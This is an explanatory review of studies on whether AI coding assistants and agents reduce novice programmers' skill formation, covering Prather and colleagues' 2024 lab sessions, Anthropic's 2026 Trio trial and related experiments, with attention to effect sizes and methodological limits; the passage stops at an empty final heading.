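# Whether AI coding tools erode novices' skill formation and learning

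## How beginners worked with AI in a 2024 lab study

AI coding tools write, complete and explain code in response to what a programmer types. They can solve most exercises in a first programming course, which raises the question of whether novices who use them still learn to program. Some novices are new to programming, while others are working developers who are new to a particular library, a package of ready-made code.

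Assisted performance is how well or how fast someone does a task while AI is available, whereas skill formation is gaining the ability to do or understand the task without help. Before AI coding tools, a working program was fair evidence of both performance and skill. Now a student can hand in working code without being able to trace what it does or adapt it to a new request, as *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out. To measure learning, researchers therefore need an unaided test, which people take without AI after the work is over.

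An inline suggestion is code that a tool such as GitHub Copilot proposes in the editor as the user types. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions and writes code in a separate conversation. A coding agent edits files, runs the code and fixes errors on its own. In *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, Alenezi (2026) distinguishes a tool, which helps with a task that a human carries out, from an agent, which accepts a goal, plans and carries out the steps, and returns a result for the human to review.

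Experimenters often report results as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD). The SD measures how widely scores spread. If one group averages 70 points and another 65, and the SD is 10, the effect size is 0.5. Cohen's d and Hedges' g are two versions of this number.

### One loop problem, with Copilot and ChatGPT

*The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the worry about beginners. The researchers watched 21 students, one at a time, write the same C++ program. The students came from a 27-person introductory programming class at a small American research university and received extra credit for taking part. The program had to read whole numbers until the user entered a zero, then report whether more of them had been positive or negative. It mainly tested loops, which the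 course had introduced two weeks earlier. Each student had 35 minutes, with Copilot running in the editor and ChatGPT open in the browser.

The students thought aloud as they worked, and an eye tracker recorded where on the screen they looked. Afterwards the researchers interviewed them about how helpful the tools had been. This combination of methods is the study's strength, because most earlier work on students and AI relied on surveys, which cannot show whether a student read an explanation or scrolled past it to the code.

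The students were already familiar with AI tools. Their teacher, who was also one of the researchers, had encouraged them to install Copilot on the first day, wrote code with it in front of them, and often used class time to discuss unhelpful or wrong answers from Copilot or ChatGPT. The problems they had in the lab came despite weeks of seeing the tools used sensibly.

The problem and the automatic grader came from an earlier experiment of Prather's, *Metacognitive Difficulties Faced by Novice Programmers in Automated Assessment Tools* (2018), in which 31 students attempted the same exercise without AI. *Novice programmers inaccurately monitor the quality of their work* (Cloude, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) defines metacognition as the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking in order to reach a goal. In programming it covers planning a solution, tracking progress and evaluating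 the result, and *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (2025) warns that students may hand these steps to an AI. The 2018 experiment found five metacognitive difficulties, or ways that students had trouble noticing or steering their own problem solving. In 2024 the researchers found all five again and added three that they tied to AI.

| Difficulty | First described | What goes wrong |
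|---|---|---|
| Forming | 2018 | The student is working on the right problem with a wrong idea of how to solve it |
| Dislodging | 2018 | The wrong idea survives even when the student rereads the problem |
| Assumption | 2018 | The student has a sound plan for a different problem |
| Location | 2018 | The student rushes or skips steps such as planning, and misjudges how far along the work is |
| Achievement | 2018 | The student will not give up a wrong solution because it feels nearly done |
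| Progression | 2024 | The student has fallen behind in the course and, out of false confidence, does not notice |
| Interruption | 2024 | Frequent code suggestions break the student's concentration |
| Mislead | 2024 | The tool leads the student down a wrong path |

In one example of Mislead, a student, P21, had barely started when Copilot suggested five numbered variables. P21 accepted them, deleted the fifth because the sample test had only four numbers, and built the whole program on the guess that the user would always enter four. The assignment called for any number of entries, and the program passed 1 of the grader's 25 tests. P21 inferred the number four from the sample, but the researchers trace the idea of a fixed number of entries to Copilot's suggestion.

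Classifying a student's difficulties requires judgment. Two researchers labeled the first sessions separately and compared their labels until agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), then divided up the rest. The paper's summary table and case descriptions also appear to swap the labels Interruption and Progression for several students, so the counts of those two types are unreliable, but the number of students with at least one difficulty is unaffected.

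### A slow session and a fast one

One student, P4, read the problem twice and then confidently began solving a different one. P4 typed a condition that checked whether each number was even or odd, and added variables to count the evens and the odds. Copilot had not suggested this. But once those variable names were in the file, it generated long blocks of code for the even-or-odd problem. P4 accepted them and soon had a nearly complete solution to the wrong problem.

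The tests failed. P4 reread the assignment, did not spot the mistake, and asked ChatGPT an unrelated question about how to find an absolute value in C++. After a fifth rereading, P4 pasted in the code and the expected outputs. ChatGPT answered that the counting variables had no starting values, which was a real bug but not the underlying mistake. P4 fixed it with some excitement, submitted, failed again, and blamed the spacing of the output. After looking at the assignment once more, P4 realized, "I've been doing this wrong the entire time." P4 had a correct program within three minutes, about 23 minutes into the session.

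Those 23 minutes began with P4's own error, a clear case of Assumption, which students also showed in 2018 without AI. The tools then helped P4 continue in the wrong direction. A beginner who writes an even-or-odd program by hand has time to notice that the assignment never mentions even numbers. P4 instead had a page of plausible code, and then a chat assistant that repaired its details. P4 recovered by rereading the assignment. Afterwards, P4 complained that Copilot had kept interrupting, but credited ChatGPT with "some critical thinking".

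One student, P19, finished in five minutes. P19 read the problem and named variables for the current number, the positives and the negatives. Those names alone were enough for Copilot to generate the loop that P19 wanted. P19 read the loop, checked it against the assignment, and accepted it. When P19 typed "if", Copilot suggested the whole final comparison, which P19 also read before accepting. The program passed after a small correction to the wording of its output.

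P4 and P19 both typed a few descriptive names and accepted large blocks of code, but P19 knew what the code should look like before it appeared and so could check it in seconds. P2, who was nearly as fast at under seven minutes, accepted only 2 of about 20 suggestions and ignored the rest, several of which were wrong. Prather and colleagues call this skill "negative expertise", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for knowledge of what does not work. Students who had some of it could use Copilot's suggestions or dismiss them, but those who lacked it had to stop and consider each one, at the point in the task when stopping hurt them most.

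### Twenty finished programs

Eleven of the 21 students showed no metacognitive difficulty. They all finished in time and took 12 minutes on average, according to the paper's data for each student. The other ten struggled and took nearly 23 minutes on average, and one of them did not finish in time.

The paper also reports that students who struggled accepted more of Copilot's suggestions, 34.1% against 24.5% for the others. These averages can be reproduced only by counting P1 as having no difficulties, although P1 had five and never finished. With P1 counted among the strugglers, the averages are 32.5% and 25.1%. The remaining gap is largely due to three students who accepted about half of the suggestions they saw. The medians were closer, at 31% for the strugglers and 28% for the others, and four of the ten strugglers accepted 22% or less. P19, the fastest student, accepted 33%. The share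 of suggestions a beginner accepts is therefore a poor sign of whether they are struggling, and the researchers advise against using it as a measure because students may accept code that is wrong or that they do not understand.

In 2018, without AI, 11 of 31 students ran out of time, compared with 1 of 21 in 2024 with AI. That difference is larger than chance alone would usually produce in groups this small, and it is evidence that AI helps students perform better while they are using it. But the comparison also worried the researchers, because every student who failed in 2018 knew it, having no working program after 35 minutes. In 2024, students with the same kinds of difficulty had a program that passed every test, and in the researchers' judgment, most of them thought they understood more than they did, which the paper calls an illusion of competence.

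P7 is the clearest instance. The student told the researchers that ChatGPT was "more like a personal tutor" and asked it for instructions without the full answer. ChatGPT gave six steps of instructions, then the full answer anyway. P7 read the first step, scrolled down and copied the code. The code used a loop that runs until something inside it breaks out, and P7 had to ask the researcher in the room, "How does a loop stop?" After several more rounds of copying, the program passed every test.

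P17 had a similar session. This student tried to fit pieces of ChatGPT's program into a half-built one but put them in the wrong places, and eventually deleted everything and pasted in ChatGPT's whole program. In the interview, P17 said ChatGPT "acts like a teacher". The session is an example of delegation, which means having the AI write or fix the code without working out why it is right.

Students can come away from this feeling competent partly because AI removes their most reliable evidence that they don't understand something, such as a loop that does not work. When each failure leads to new code that gets a little further, the student can explain every step as something they more or less knew. P7, for example, said "That's all I forgot" about the last bug, a missing output command that ChatGPT supplied.

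Students can also lose track of whether they are using AI. P3, one of the fast group, denied having used Copilot, although the recording shows P3 typing its suggestions character by character. Perhaps P3 had meant to write those lines anyway. Either way, surveys that ask students how much they use AI should be treated with some caution.

### How far the evidence reaches

*The Widening Gap* is good evidence about how beginners work with AI coding tools, but weak evidence about how much they learn. Prather and colleagues say they did not measure learning outcomes. The claim that P7 learned little is a reasonable inference from one session, but nobody asked P7 to write a second loop the next day without ChatGPT. An unaided test like that would have settled the question. Anthropic's 2026 trial gave developers new to a library an unaided test, and those who had worked with AI scored lower.

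The study also had no concurrent control group. The 2018 students serve as a comparison, but they were in a different class, and their teacher had not built the course around AI. It is also unclear which of the nine students who struggled but finished would have failed on their own. The researchers believe these students would not have finished, but concede that they might have; 20 of the 31 students in 2018 did.

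Students with lower course grades had more of the AI-related difficulties, with a correlation of −0.50 (on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). Grades had almost the same correlation, −0.48, with the five difficulties that predate AI. The simplest explanation is that students who arrived less prepared had more trouble of every kind, rather than that AI harms weaker students in particular. But the grades came from weekly quizzes in a course that used AI throughout, so relying on AI in the early weeks may already have lowered some of them. One measurement of 21 students at one university is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

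The illusion of competence should also be interpreted cautiously. The researchers inferred it by comparing what students said in interviews with what they had done on screen. This evidence is persuasive for P7 but more debatable for a student like P9, who said, perhaps correctly, "I could have eventually figured it out". Overconfidence among beginners is not new. Cloude and colleagues found that students in an introductory course misjudged the quality of their own work and their classmates'. Two of the five difficulties from 2018, Location and Achievement, already involve a false sense of progress. The difference with AI seems to be that overconfident students now finish their programs without having their overconfidence corrected.

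The study did not show that the gap in its title is widening, because it did not measure the gap twice or compare students with and without AI. Completion is the only outcome it can compare with 2018, and almost everyone finished, so any gap in completion between stronger and weaker students had nearly closed. The paper argues that a gap in understanding grows even when students finish their programs, but its closing sentence is conditional: the gap "may grow even wider" unless teachers address metacognition directly. Some later writers have dropped the condition. *Generative AI in Programming Education*, by Craig, Denny and colleagues, documents a 2025 seminar of computing educators at which Hieke Keuning of Utrecht University cited the paper for the statement that researchers have "observed" a widening gap. The researchers in the 2024 study observed two styles of work and had good reason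 to worry about where the difference leads.

### Newer tools and later studies

The lab sessions now reflect an earlier stage of the technology. Students in 2024 copied code between a browser tab and an editor, and the tools often failed to help them. At one point, P11's only remaining bug was that the counters had no starting values, but ChatGPT advised undoing a correct line. By the summer of 2025, coding agents were running inside the ordinary editor, as Christopher Hundhausen of Oregon State University told the same seminar. The developer describes the requirements in plain English, and the agent changes the code directly.

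That probably makes Interruption and Mislead rarer on a first-course loop problem. P4 might never have counted even numbers, provided the student gave the agent the assignment text and not a mistaken summary of it. But P7 and P17 did not understand the code that solved their problem, and a tool that produces correct code at the first attempt gives a student even less reason to learn how the code works.

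Later observations partly agree with these findings. In the closest study, *Observing Without Doing* (Hak, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), 14 students at the University of Southern California thought aloud through three C++ tasks, using any resources they liked. Nine used AI for a familiar exercise, finding the largest of a series of numbers, and twelve used it for each of the two harder tasks, a countdown timer and a game of their own design. One student asked how to get started, received a complete program, and spent nine minutes working with it, much as P7 had in the earlier study. Hak and colleagues call this pattern pseudo-apprenticeship. An apprentice watches an expert, then practices with help, then works alone, but these students attended closely to expert solutions without moving on to practice. Like the participants in the earlier study, they described their AI use in ways that did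 not match what they did.

Hak and colleagues deliberately recruited regular AI users. Of the 57 students who responded, they turned away 33 because they had never used AI tools or had not used them on recent assignments. The result therefore describes students who already rely on AI and provides little evidence of how common they are.

*How Do Novice Programmers Solve Code-Tracing Problems When ChatGPT Is Available* (Adeeb and Muldner, 2025) reports a different result. Adeeb and Muldner gave 21 novices code-tracing problems, in which the student works out by hand what a given program does. The students worked independently substantially more than the researchers had expected from reports of over-reliance. The blog Third Bit (2026) objects that, without a comparison group, such a study can only describe how these particular students behaved. That objection is fair, and it applies equally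 to *The Widening Gap*. Both results may well be right, since tracing a program is a different kind of task from writing one.

In *Scaffolding Autocomplete*, a later experiment by Prather, MacNeil and colleagues (2026), one condition showed students several inline suggestions at once. In written reflections, 68% said they preferred this version because it made them slow down and think about the line and the purpose of the code. This preference doesn't show that they learned more, but it suggests that some of the trouble in 2024 came from how Copilot presented its code, which designers can change.

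Other researchers have added what the 2024 study lacked. *Efficiency or Understanding* (2025) compared novices with and without ChatGPT, tested both groups afterwards, and reported a trade-off between efficiency and understanding. In the Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, which had 275 students, those with AI scored higher on the task but showed no significant difference in understanding. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), an experiment with 78 people, found that those with unrestricted AI kept up their output but were markedly worse at maintaining the code afterwards.

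## Anthropic's 2026 trial with developers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) included a group working without AI and a test afterwards, both of which the 2024 lab sessions lacked. Judy Hanwen Shen did the work on a fellowship at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and Alex Tamkin works there. They recruited 52 programmers and randomly assigned 26 to work with an AI assistant and 26 to work without one. None had used Trio, the library they were about to learn, but they were not novice programmers, since all of them wrote Python at least once a week.

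### Two tasks and a quiz

Trio is a library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a server. Developers often learn this kind of programming on the job. After a short warm-up without AI, participants had at most 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. They wrote a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Each task came with starter code and a brief explanation of the concepts it required, much like a self-guided tutorial.

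Both groups could search the web. The AI group also had a chat assistant, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution to either task if asked. The instructions encouraged that group to use the assistant and told everyone to work as fast as they could.

Participants then took an unaided 14-question quiz worth 27 points. Some questions covered concepts, such as what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks fails with an unhandled error. Others required participants to predict what a piece of code would do or identify what was wrong with it. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions because syntax errors would have made the scores harder to interpret, and because a programmer can fix such errors with a web search or a question to an AI. They wanted to measure the skills a person needs to supervise AI-written code. That is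 a reasonable choice, but the trial therefore doesn't show whether anyone in either group could have written a Trio program alone afterwards.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping the no-AI group from using AI. In the first pilot, with 39 people, 35% of that group used it anyway. In the second, with 107 people and stronger warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Online experiments without such checks warrant caution, since a control group that secretly uses AI will tend to make AI look harmless.

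In a later pilot with 20 people, the AI group finished significantly faster and did far worse on the quiz (d = 1.7), but several people without AI had lost time to ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study. They also chose its sample size assuming an effect half as large, because small pilots often exaggerate effects.

### The quiz gap, and the figure of 17%

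In the main study, the AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the no-AI group about 67% (effect size d = 0.738, p = 0.010). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred such trials. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 26 people. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for d of roughly 0.2 to 1.3, which runs from a small effect to a very large one.

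Anthropic wrote in its summary of the trial that the AI group "scored 17% lower". This means 17 percentage points, the difference between 50% and 67%. In relative terms, the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The 17-point figure is also probably a little too high, and 15 is safer. Shen and Tamkin put the gap at 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, and Anthropic's chart shows the no-AI group at about 65%, although the text beside it gives 67%. Shen and Tamkin posted a revised version on 1 February 2026, but their note on the changes lists only typos in the table of participants and a corrected link.

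The AI group finished in about 23 minutes on average and the no-AI group in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). This is weak evidence that AI saves no time, for several reasons. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, so the no-AI average understates how long the work would have taken them. Some people with AI spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it. Nine retyped the assistant's code by hand, and another four mixed retyping with pasting.

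The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, calculates that the AI users were about 25% faster if one excludes those who retyped the assistant's code by hand. This suggests that the trial's time result would not carry over to a tool that puts code straight into the file, but it is not an estimate of AI's effect on speed, because dropping people after the fact undoes the random assignment. Retyping did not improve learning, since people who retyped the code scored about the same as people who pasted it.

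### Errors as practice

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, but their explanation is that people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks. The median was three errors without AI and one with it. Of the 12 people who met no errors, ten had the assistant.

The kind of error also matters. Many were typos in names, which teach little, but others came from Trio itself. A programmer who calls an asynchronous function without the keyword "await" gets a warning that the function never ran, and has to work out what "await" does in order to fix the mistake. The quiz later tested this. GPT-4o's code already had the keyword in the right place, so a person who accepted the code could finish the task without thinking about what "await" does.

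This explanation is plausible and fits the pattern of scores, but the trial did not test it, because it did not assign participants to encounter more or fewer errors. *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* (2026), a critique on a programmer's blog, points out that four participants who went back and forth with the assistant over faulty code spent longer on the tasks than any other AI users and scored lowest. The critique argues that if time and errors build skill, these four should have done well.

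Shen and Tamkin's idea is that people learn by resolving errors on their own, not merely by seeing error messages, so the objection doesn't count against it. These four developers had the assistant resolve their errors, and their low scores are about what the idea predicts. Low scores would also be expected if the four simply found Trio hard.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns, based on what they asked, how often they asked, and how much code they wrote themselves.

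| Pattern | What people did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Had the assistant fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
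| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups include 24 of the 26 people in the AI group. One recording was missing, and the paper doesn't explain why the other person was left out. Weighted by group size, the six scores average about 51%, which matches the AI group's overall result, but few people were in a group that scored near that average. The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as the people who had no AI.

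Anthropic notes in its summary that the analysis does not establish a causal link, so the results do not show that AI does no harm to people who ask it good questions. Shen and Tamkin are less careful in their abstract, where they come close to that conclusion by writing that three of the patterns "preserve learning outcomes".

Participants chose their own pattern of AI use. A developer who already understands asynchronous code knows which conceptual questions to ask and would probably have scored well without an assistant, while one who is lost is more likely to paste in an error message. The no-AI group must have included both kinds of developer, and its average reflects both, so it is unfair to compare that average with the scores of only the more successful AI users. A fair comparison would use only the people in the no-AI group who would have asked conceptual questions if they had been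 given an assistant, but nobody knows who they were.

The groups are tiny, too. The 86% is the average of two people.

The four participants who gradually came to rely on the assistant are perhaps the most informative. They began by asking questions, like the conceptual group, and then let the assistant write all the code. According to Shen and Tamkin, they did badly largely because they had mastered none of the concepts in the second task. Because this compares what the same people learned from different parts of the work, differences in ability between people explain less of the result. Still, the second task came later, when less time remained, and a person may stop trying to understand because the material has become too hard. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using the assistant to separate these possibilities.

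### Who took part, and under what conditions

Most of the participants were experienced programmers, although Anthropic describes them as "mostly junior". In Shen and Tamkin's table, 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more, and only four for three years or less. Since 38 had already used asyncio, Python's built-in library for asynchronous work, most were learning a second way to do something they had met before. That is common at work, but these participants had far more experience than the student in the 2024 study who had to ask how a loop stops.

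*Opinionated Read*, a software engineer's commentary on the paper, draws a hopeful conclusion from the least experienced participants, who seemed to work much faster with AI without scoring lower on the quiz. But there were only four of them, two in each group, which is too few to support a claim about junior developers in either direction. Shen and Tamkin report that the no-AI group had a higher average quiz score at every level of experience.

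The random split left a few differences between the groups. Before the trial, six people in the no-AI group and three in the AI group got a perfect score on a five-question check of asynchronous concepts, but the AI group was quicker in the warm-up. Adjusting for warm-up time barely changed the main result (d = 0.725).

The trial's conditions probably encouraged participants to let the AI do the work. They received a flat $150, had no job that depended on knowing Trio, and were told to hurry, though they knew a quiz would follow. One person in the AI group wrote afterwards, "I feel like I got lazy", and another said the time limit made them rush more than usual to get code working, at the expense of understanding it. The trial therefore measures the effects of giving people an assistant and encouraging them to use it under time pressure, conditions that resemble many workplaces. A developer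 who has set aside an afternoon to learn a library may use the same assistant quite differently.

*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* rejects the trial's comparison between developers with and without AI. The coding platform was unfamiliar, built for job interviews, and apparently lacked ordinary conveniences such as code completion. On this view, the trial compared people who had tools with people who had none, and put the second group under more stress. This is a fair objection to the speed result but a less convincing one to the quiz result, because the no-AI group scored higher even though stress and poor tools would normally be expected to lower its scores.

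Both blog critiques also object that a quiz taken minutes after the task measures recall rather than skill, and Anthropic agrees that the trial does not settle the effect on longer-term learning. A gap on an immediate quiz could fade as both groups forget, but it need not. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment in which 41% of students who had used AI could not recall a single line of their code two days later, compared with 4% of those who had not.

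Goedecke accepts as obvious that people who hand a task to AI learn less from it, but argues that they could learn as much or more overall by completing more tasks. If a developer learned only 75% as much from each task, they would need to complete a third more tasks in the same time to learn the same amount, and saving two minutes on a 25-minute job is far too little for that. Today's coding agents may well save more time, but they may also reduce the learning from each task further. Goedecke also notes that GPT-4o was already dated when the trial took place. That matters more for speed than for learning, since GPT-4o could solve both tasks outright and a stronger model could not have offered much more help.

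### Whether people can still check AI-written code

Shen and Tamkin care about debugging because they think work is moving toward AI writing most of the code and people checking it. Junior developers who learned with an assistant doing the difficult parts may not be able to notice when the code is wrong. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Lenharo (2026) something similar in *Is AI ruining our skills?*. He said people can perform well because they are "basically borrowing skills from the AI", without developing the skills themselves.

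The trial supports this worry somewhat, but only indirectly, because answering a debugging question about a short snippet differs from reviewing a large AI-written program. *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* argues that people are unlikely to catch faults in AI-written code by reading it, since there is too much of it, and recommends thorough automated tests instead. Someone still has to decide what the tests should check, which requires understanding what the code is for.

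Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, came closer to measuring how well people check code. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers who knew some Java. Each wrote one small piece of code alone and another with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted four bugs in each piece and asked the participants to find them without AI. On average, they found 88.5% of the bugs in code they had written themselves and 80% in code they had produced with the assistant. In code they had never seen, which had five bugs, they found 66.9%.

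People knew less about the code after working with the assistant than after writing it themselves, but they still knew something about it. Programming took about 15 minutes with the assistant and 25 without, while finding bugs took only half a minute longer with it. The tasks involved only single methods, though, and several participants expected the difference to grow with the size of the program. Five participants also said that their own mistakes while programming had shown them where to look for bugs, which gives a little independent support to Shen and Tamkin's account of errors.

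Smaller studies are less clear. Oertel and colleagues report that *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. That study had 21 participants, too few to rule out a moderate loss. Oertel and colleagues also describe a 15-person experiment by Qiao and colleagues in which Copilot improved participants' performance on an existing code base but not their understanding of it.

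### The argument about coding agents

Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than their chat assistant did. A person using a chat assistant has to work out what to ask, and some participants reread the instructions and rewrote their questions several times, which may have helped them learn. Because an agent requires much less of this, they call their result a lower bound on how much thinking people hand over to AI. Their reasoning is sensible, but they did not test an agent. In their trial, 21 of the 25 AI users they could observe asked for at least one explanation, and we can only guess whether people using agents would ask for fewer.

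The nearest test is *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 54 computer science students built a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users produced more accurate programs in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code (d above 0.80). When both groups later had to extend their programs without the agent, the agent users' advantage mostly disappeared.

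This supports the direction of Shen and Tamkin's prediction, but not the lower bound itself. Balepur and colleagues had no group without AI, and they restricted their chatbot, whereas GPT-4o in the Trio trial would write the whole solution. They also measured how well students understood a program they had just made, which they distinguish from learning a skill that carries over to the next program. Among the agent users, the seven who at some point approved changes file by file answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically. However, the seven already knew more about web programming.

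## Experiments and practice records that test the effect on students

Students usually score higher on programming exercises when they use AI. Researchers disagree about whether these students know less afterwards, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how long the students worked and what the tests covered.

### Two experiments that found no loss

Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, ran one of the earliest controlled experiments. They taught Python to 69 children aged 10 to 17 who had never written code as text. About half could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned a plain-English description into code. Over seven training sessions, the children worked through 45 tasks and had to change a program by hand after each task.

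The Codex group got further in the coding tasks, scored 1.8 times as high and needed roughly half the time. They did no worse when changing programs by hand. The two groups did not differ significantly on tests taken without Codex right after the training and a week later, though the Codex group was slightly ahead on the later test.

The changes by hand probably matter, because a child who had just generated a program had to work on code without help minutes later. So the experiment is good evidence that beginners can use a code generator in a course built this way, but weaker evidence about a student who hands in the generated program and moves on. It was also small, with about 35 children in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.7 SD or more.

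The Technical University of Munich trial had four times as many participants. Students in an introductory course had 90 minutes for an exercise in concurrent programming, in which several parts of a program run at once. One group could use ChatGPT, another could use Iris, a tutor built at the university that gives hints but no full solutions, and a third could use only ordinary web resources. Iris' *Study Results*, a page by the tutor's developers, gives average exercise scores of 71.8% for the 88 students with ChatGPT, 57.5% for the 91 with Iris and 29.9% for the 96 without AI.

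All three groups knew more at the end than at the start, and they did not differ significantly in how much they had learned (p = 0.311) or how well they understood code (p = 0.136). With about 90 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 SD. It would almost certainly have detected a gap as large as the one in Anthropic's trial (0.74 SD), but could easily have missed a loss of 0.2 SD. The researchers also dropped 177 of the original 452 participants for data quality reasons. If the filters removed different kinds of students from each group, the comparison is no longer fully randomized.

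Students rated ChatGPT as easier to use and more helpful than Iris, although they learned no more with it. The developers call this a "comfort trap". The university's summary says that the smoother progress hides "less learning", which the trial did not find.

### Recall after a shorter session

The University of New South Wales experiment did find that students learned less with ChatGPT. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, published in September 2026, reports results for 55 students, most of them in their first two years of programming. Each had 30 minutes to complete three short tasks in C, using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features removed. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks and the Google group 69%. On a quiz immediately afterwards, without access to their code, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. On the same quiz 48 hours later,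 the scores were 39% and 52%.

The gap hardly changed over the two days, so the ChatGPT group had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. This is some evidence that a gap on an immediate quiz does not soon close by itself, although two days is a short time.

It is less clear what the quiz measured. Its ten open questions covered both general programming concepts and details of the solutions the students had submitted, and the first required them to reproduce a line of their own code. Of the 29 students with ChatGPT, 15 had pasted in the task and accepted the answer, so for them this question tested memory of code they had only glanced at.

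The quiz also tested students' recall of their own code, which is different from skill. Among the 26 students without AI, 22 could accurately recall a line immediately and 17 could two days later, but this drop doesn't show that five of them had become worse programmers. Working developers forget code they wrote last month and can still write it again. A test of skill would have given both groups a new problem that needed the same ideas. The quiz is good evidence that the ChatGPT users engaged less with the work, but only indirect evidence that they were less skilled afterwards.

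The ChatGPT users also spent less time on the whole session, averaging 16 minutes compared with 24 for the students without AI. Both groups took about four minutes on the first task. On the third, the students without AI averaged 11.4 minutes and the ChatGPT users 5.9, with three of the ChatGPT users finishing in under a minute. The ChatGPT group may have remembered less simply because they spent a third less time with the material.

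The researchers chose not to adjust their results for time. ChatGPT made one group finish early, so comparing only students who took equally long would have removed part of the effect they wanted to measure. This is the right way to find out what happens to students who are given ChatGPT and stop when the work is done, but it doesn't show whether the same students would have caught up if they had spent the eight minutes they saved on more practice.

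### When both groups work equally long

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) compared students with and without access to AI who spent about equal time on a task, though the task was not programming. At Middlebury College in Vermont, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay on that topic. Some could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the rest could not. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes.

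Students who had been free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD) on a multiple-choice test taken without it straight afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), although this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted to it reduces the first gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the later test, so its result doesn't have this problem.

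This result does not apply directly to programming. The students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and the tests asked about facts they could find by reading, so they did not need to write as much. A programming student who writes less code gets less practice in the skill the course teaches. The AI group's unaided essays a week later were, if anything, slightly better (0.24 SD, p = 0.083), but college students already know how to write an essay, while beginning programmers are still learning basics such as loops.

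Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting ran two lab experiments at a German university for *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), with 107 students in the first and 69 in the second, nearly all of them beginners in Python. Every student had 45 minutes for a programming lesson in 24 short parts, each with a practice question, and some had ChatGPT alongside the lesson. Everyone took a 20-question coding test without AI before and after the lesson. These tests measure skill better than a recall quiz does because students had to write code.

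In the first experiment, the ChatGPT group improved by 5.4 questions and the others by 4.8. In the second, the improvements were 5.0 and 4.2. Neither difference was significant.

| Experiment | Time on the work | Unaided result of the AI group, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Roughly half as long with AI, on coding tasks | No significant difference |
| New South Wales | 16 minutes with AI, 24 without | 12 points lower |
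| Shen and Tamkin (Anthropic's trial) | 23 minutes with AI, 25 without | About 15 points lower |
| Lehmann and colleagues | 45 minutes for everyone | No significant difference |
| Contractor and Reyes | About 33 minutes for both groups | 7 points higher |

Time on task therefore explains some of the disagreement but not all of it. The developers in Anthropic's trial worked for nearly as long with AI as without it and still scored lower, while the children with Codex worked much faster and showed no measurable loss. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues that supports the time explanation. Exam scores fell mainly among the AI users who finished their homework fastest, and AI users who took as long as other students scored just as well. Students who rush through homework may also differ from the rest in other ways.

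Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 other experiments on AI and learning, so a loss is not the usual result outside programming. But many experiments in this field test tools that researchers have restricted or adapted for teaching, which makes the average weak evidence about ordinary ChatGPT.

### Asking for solutions, asking for explanations

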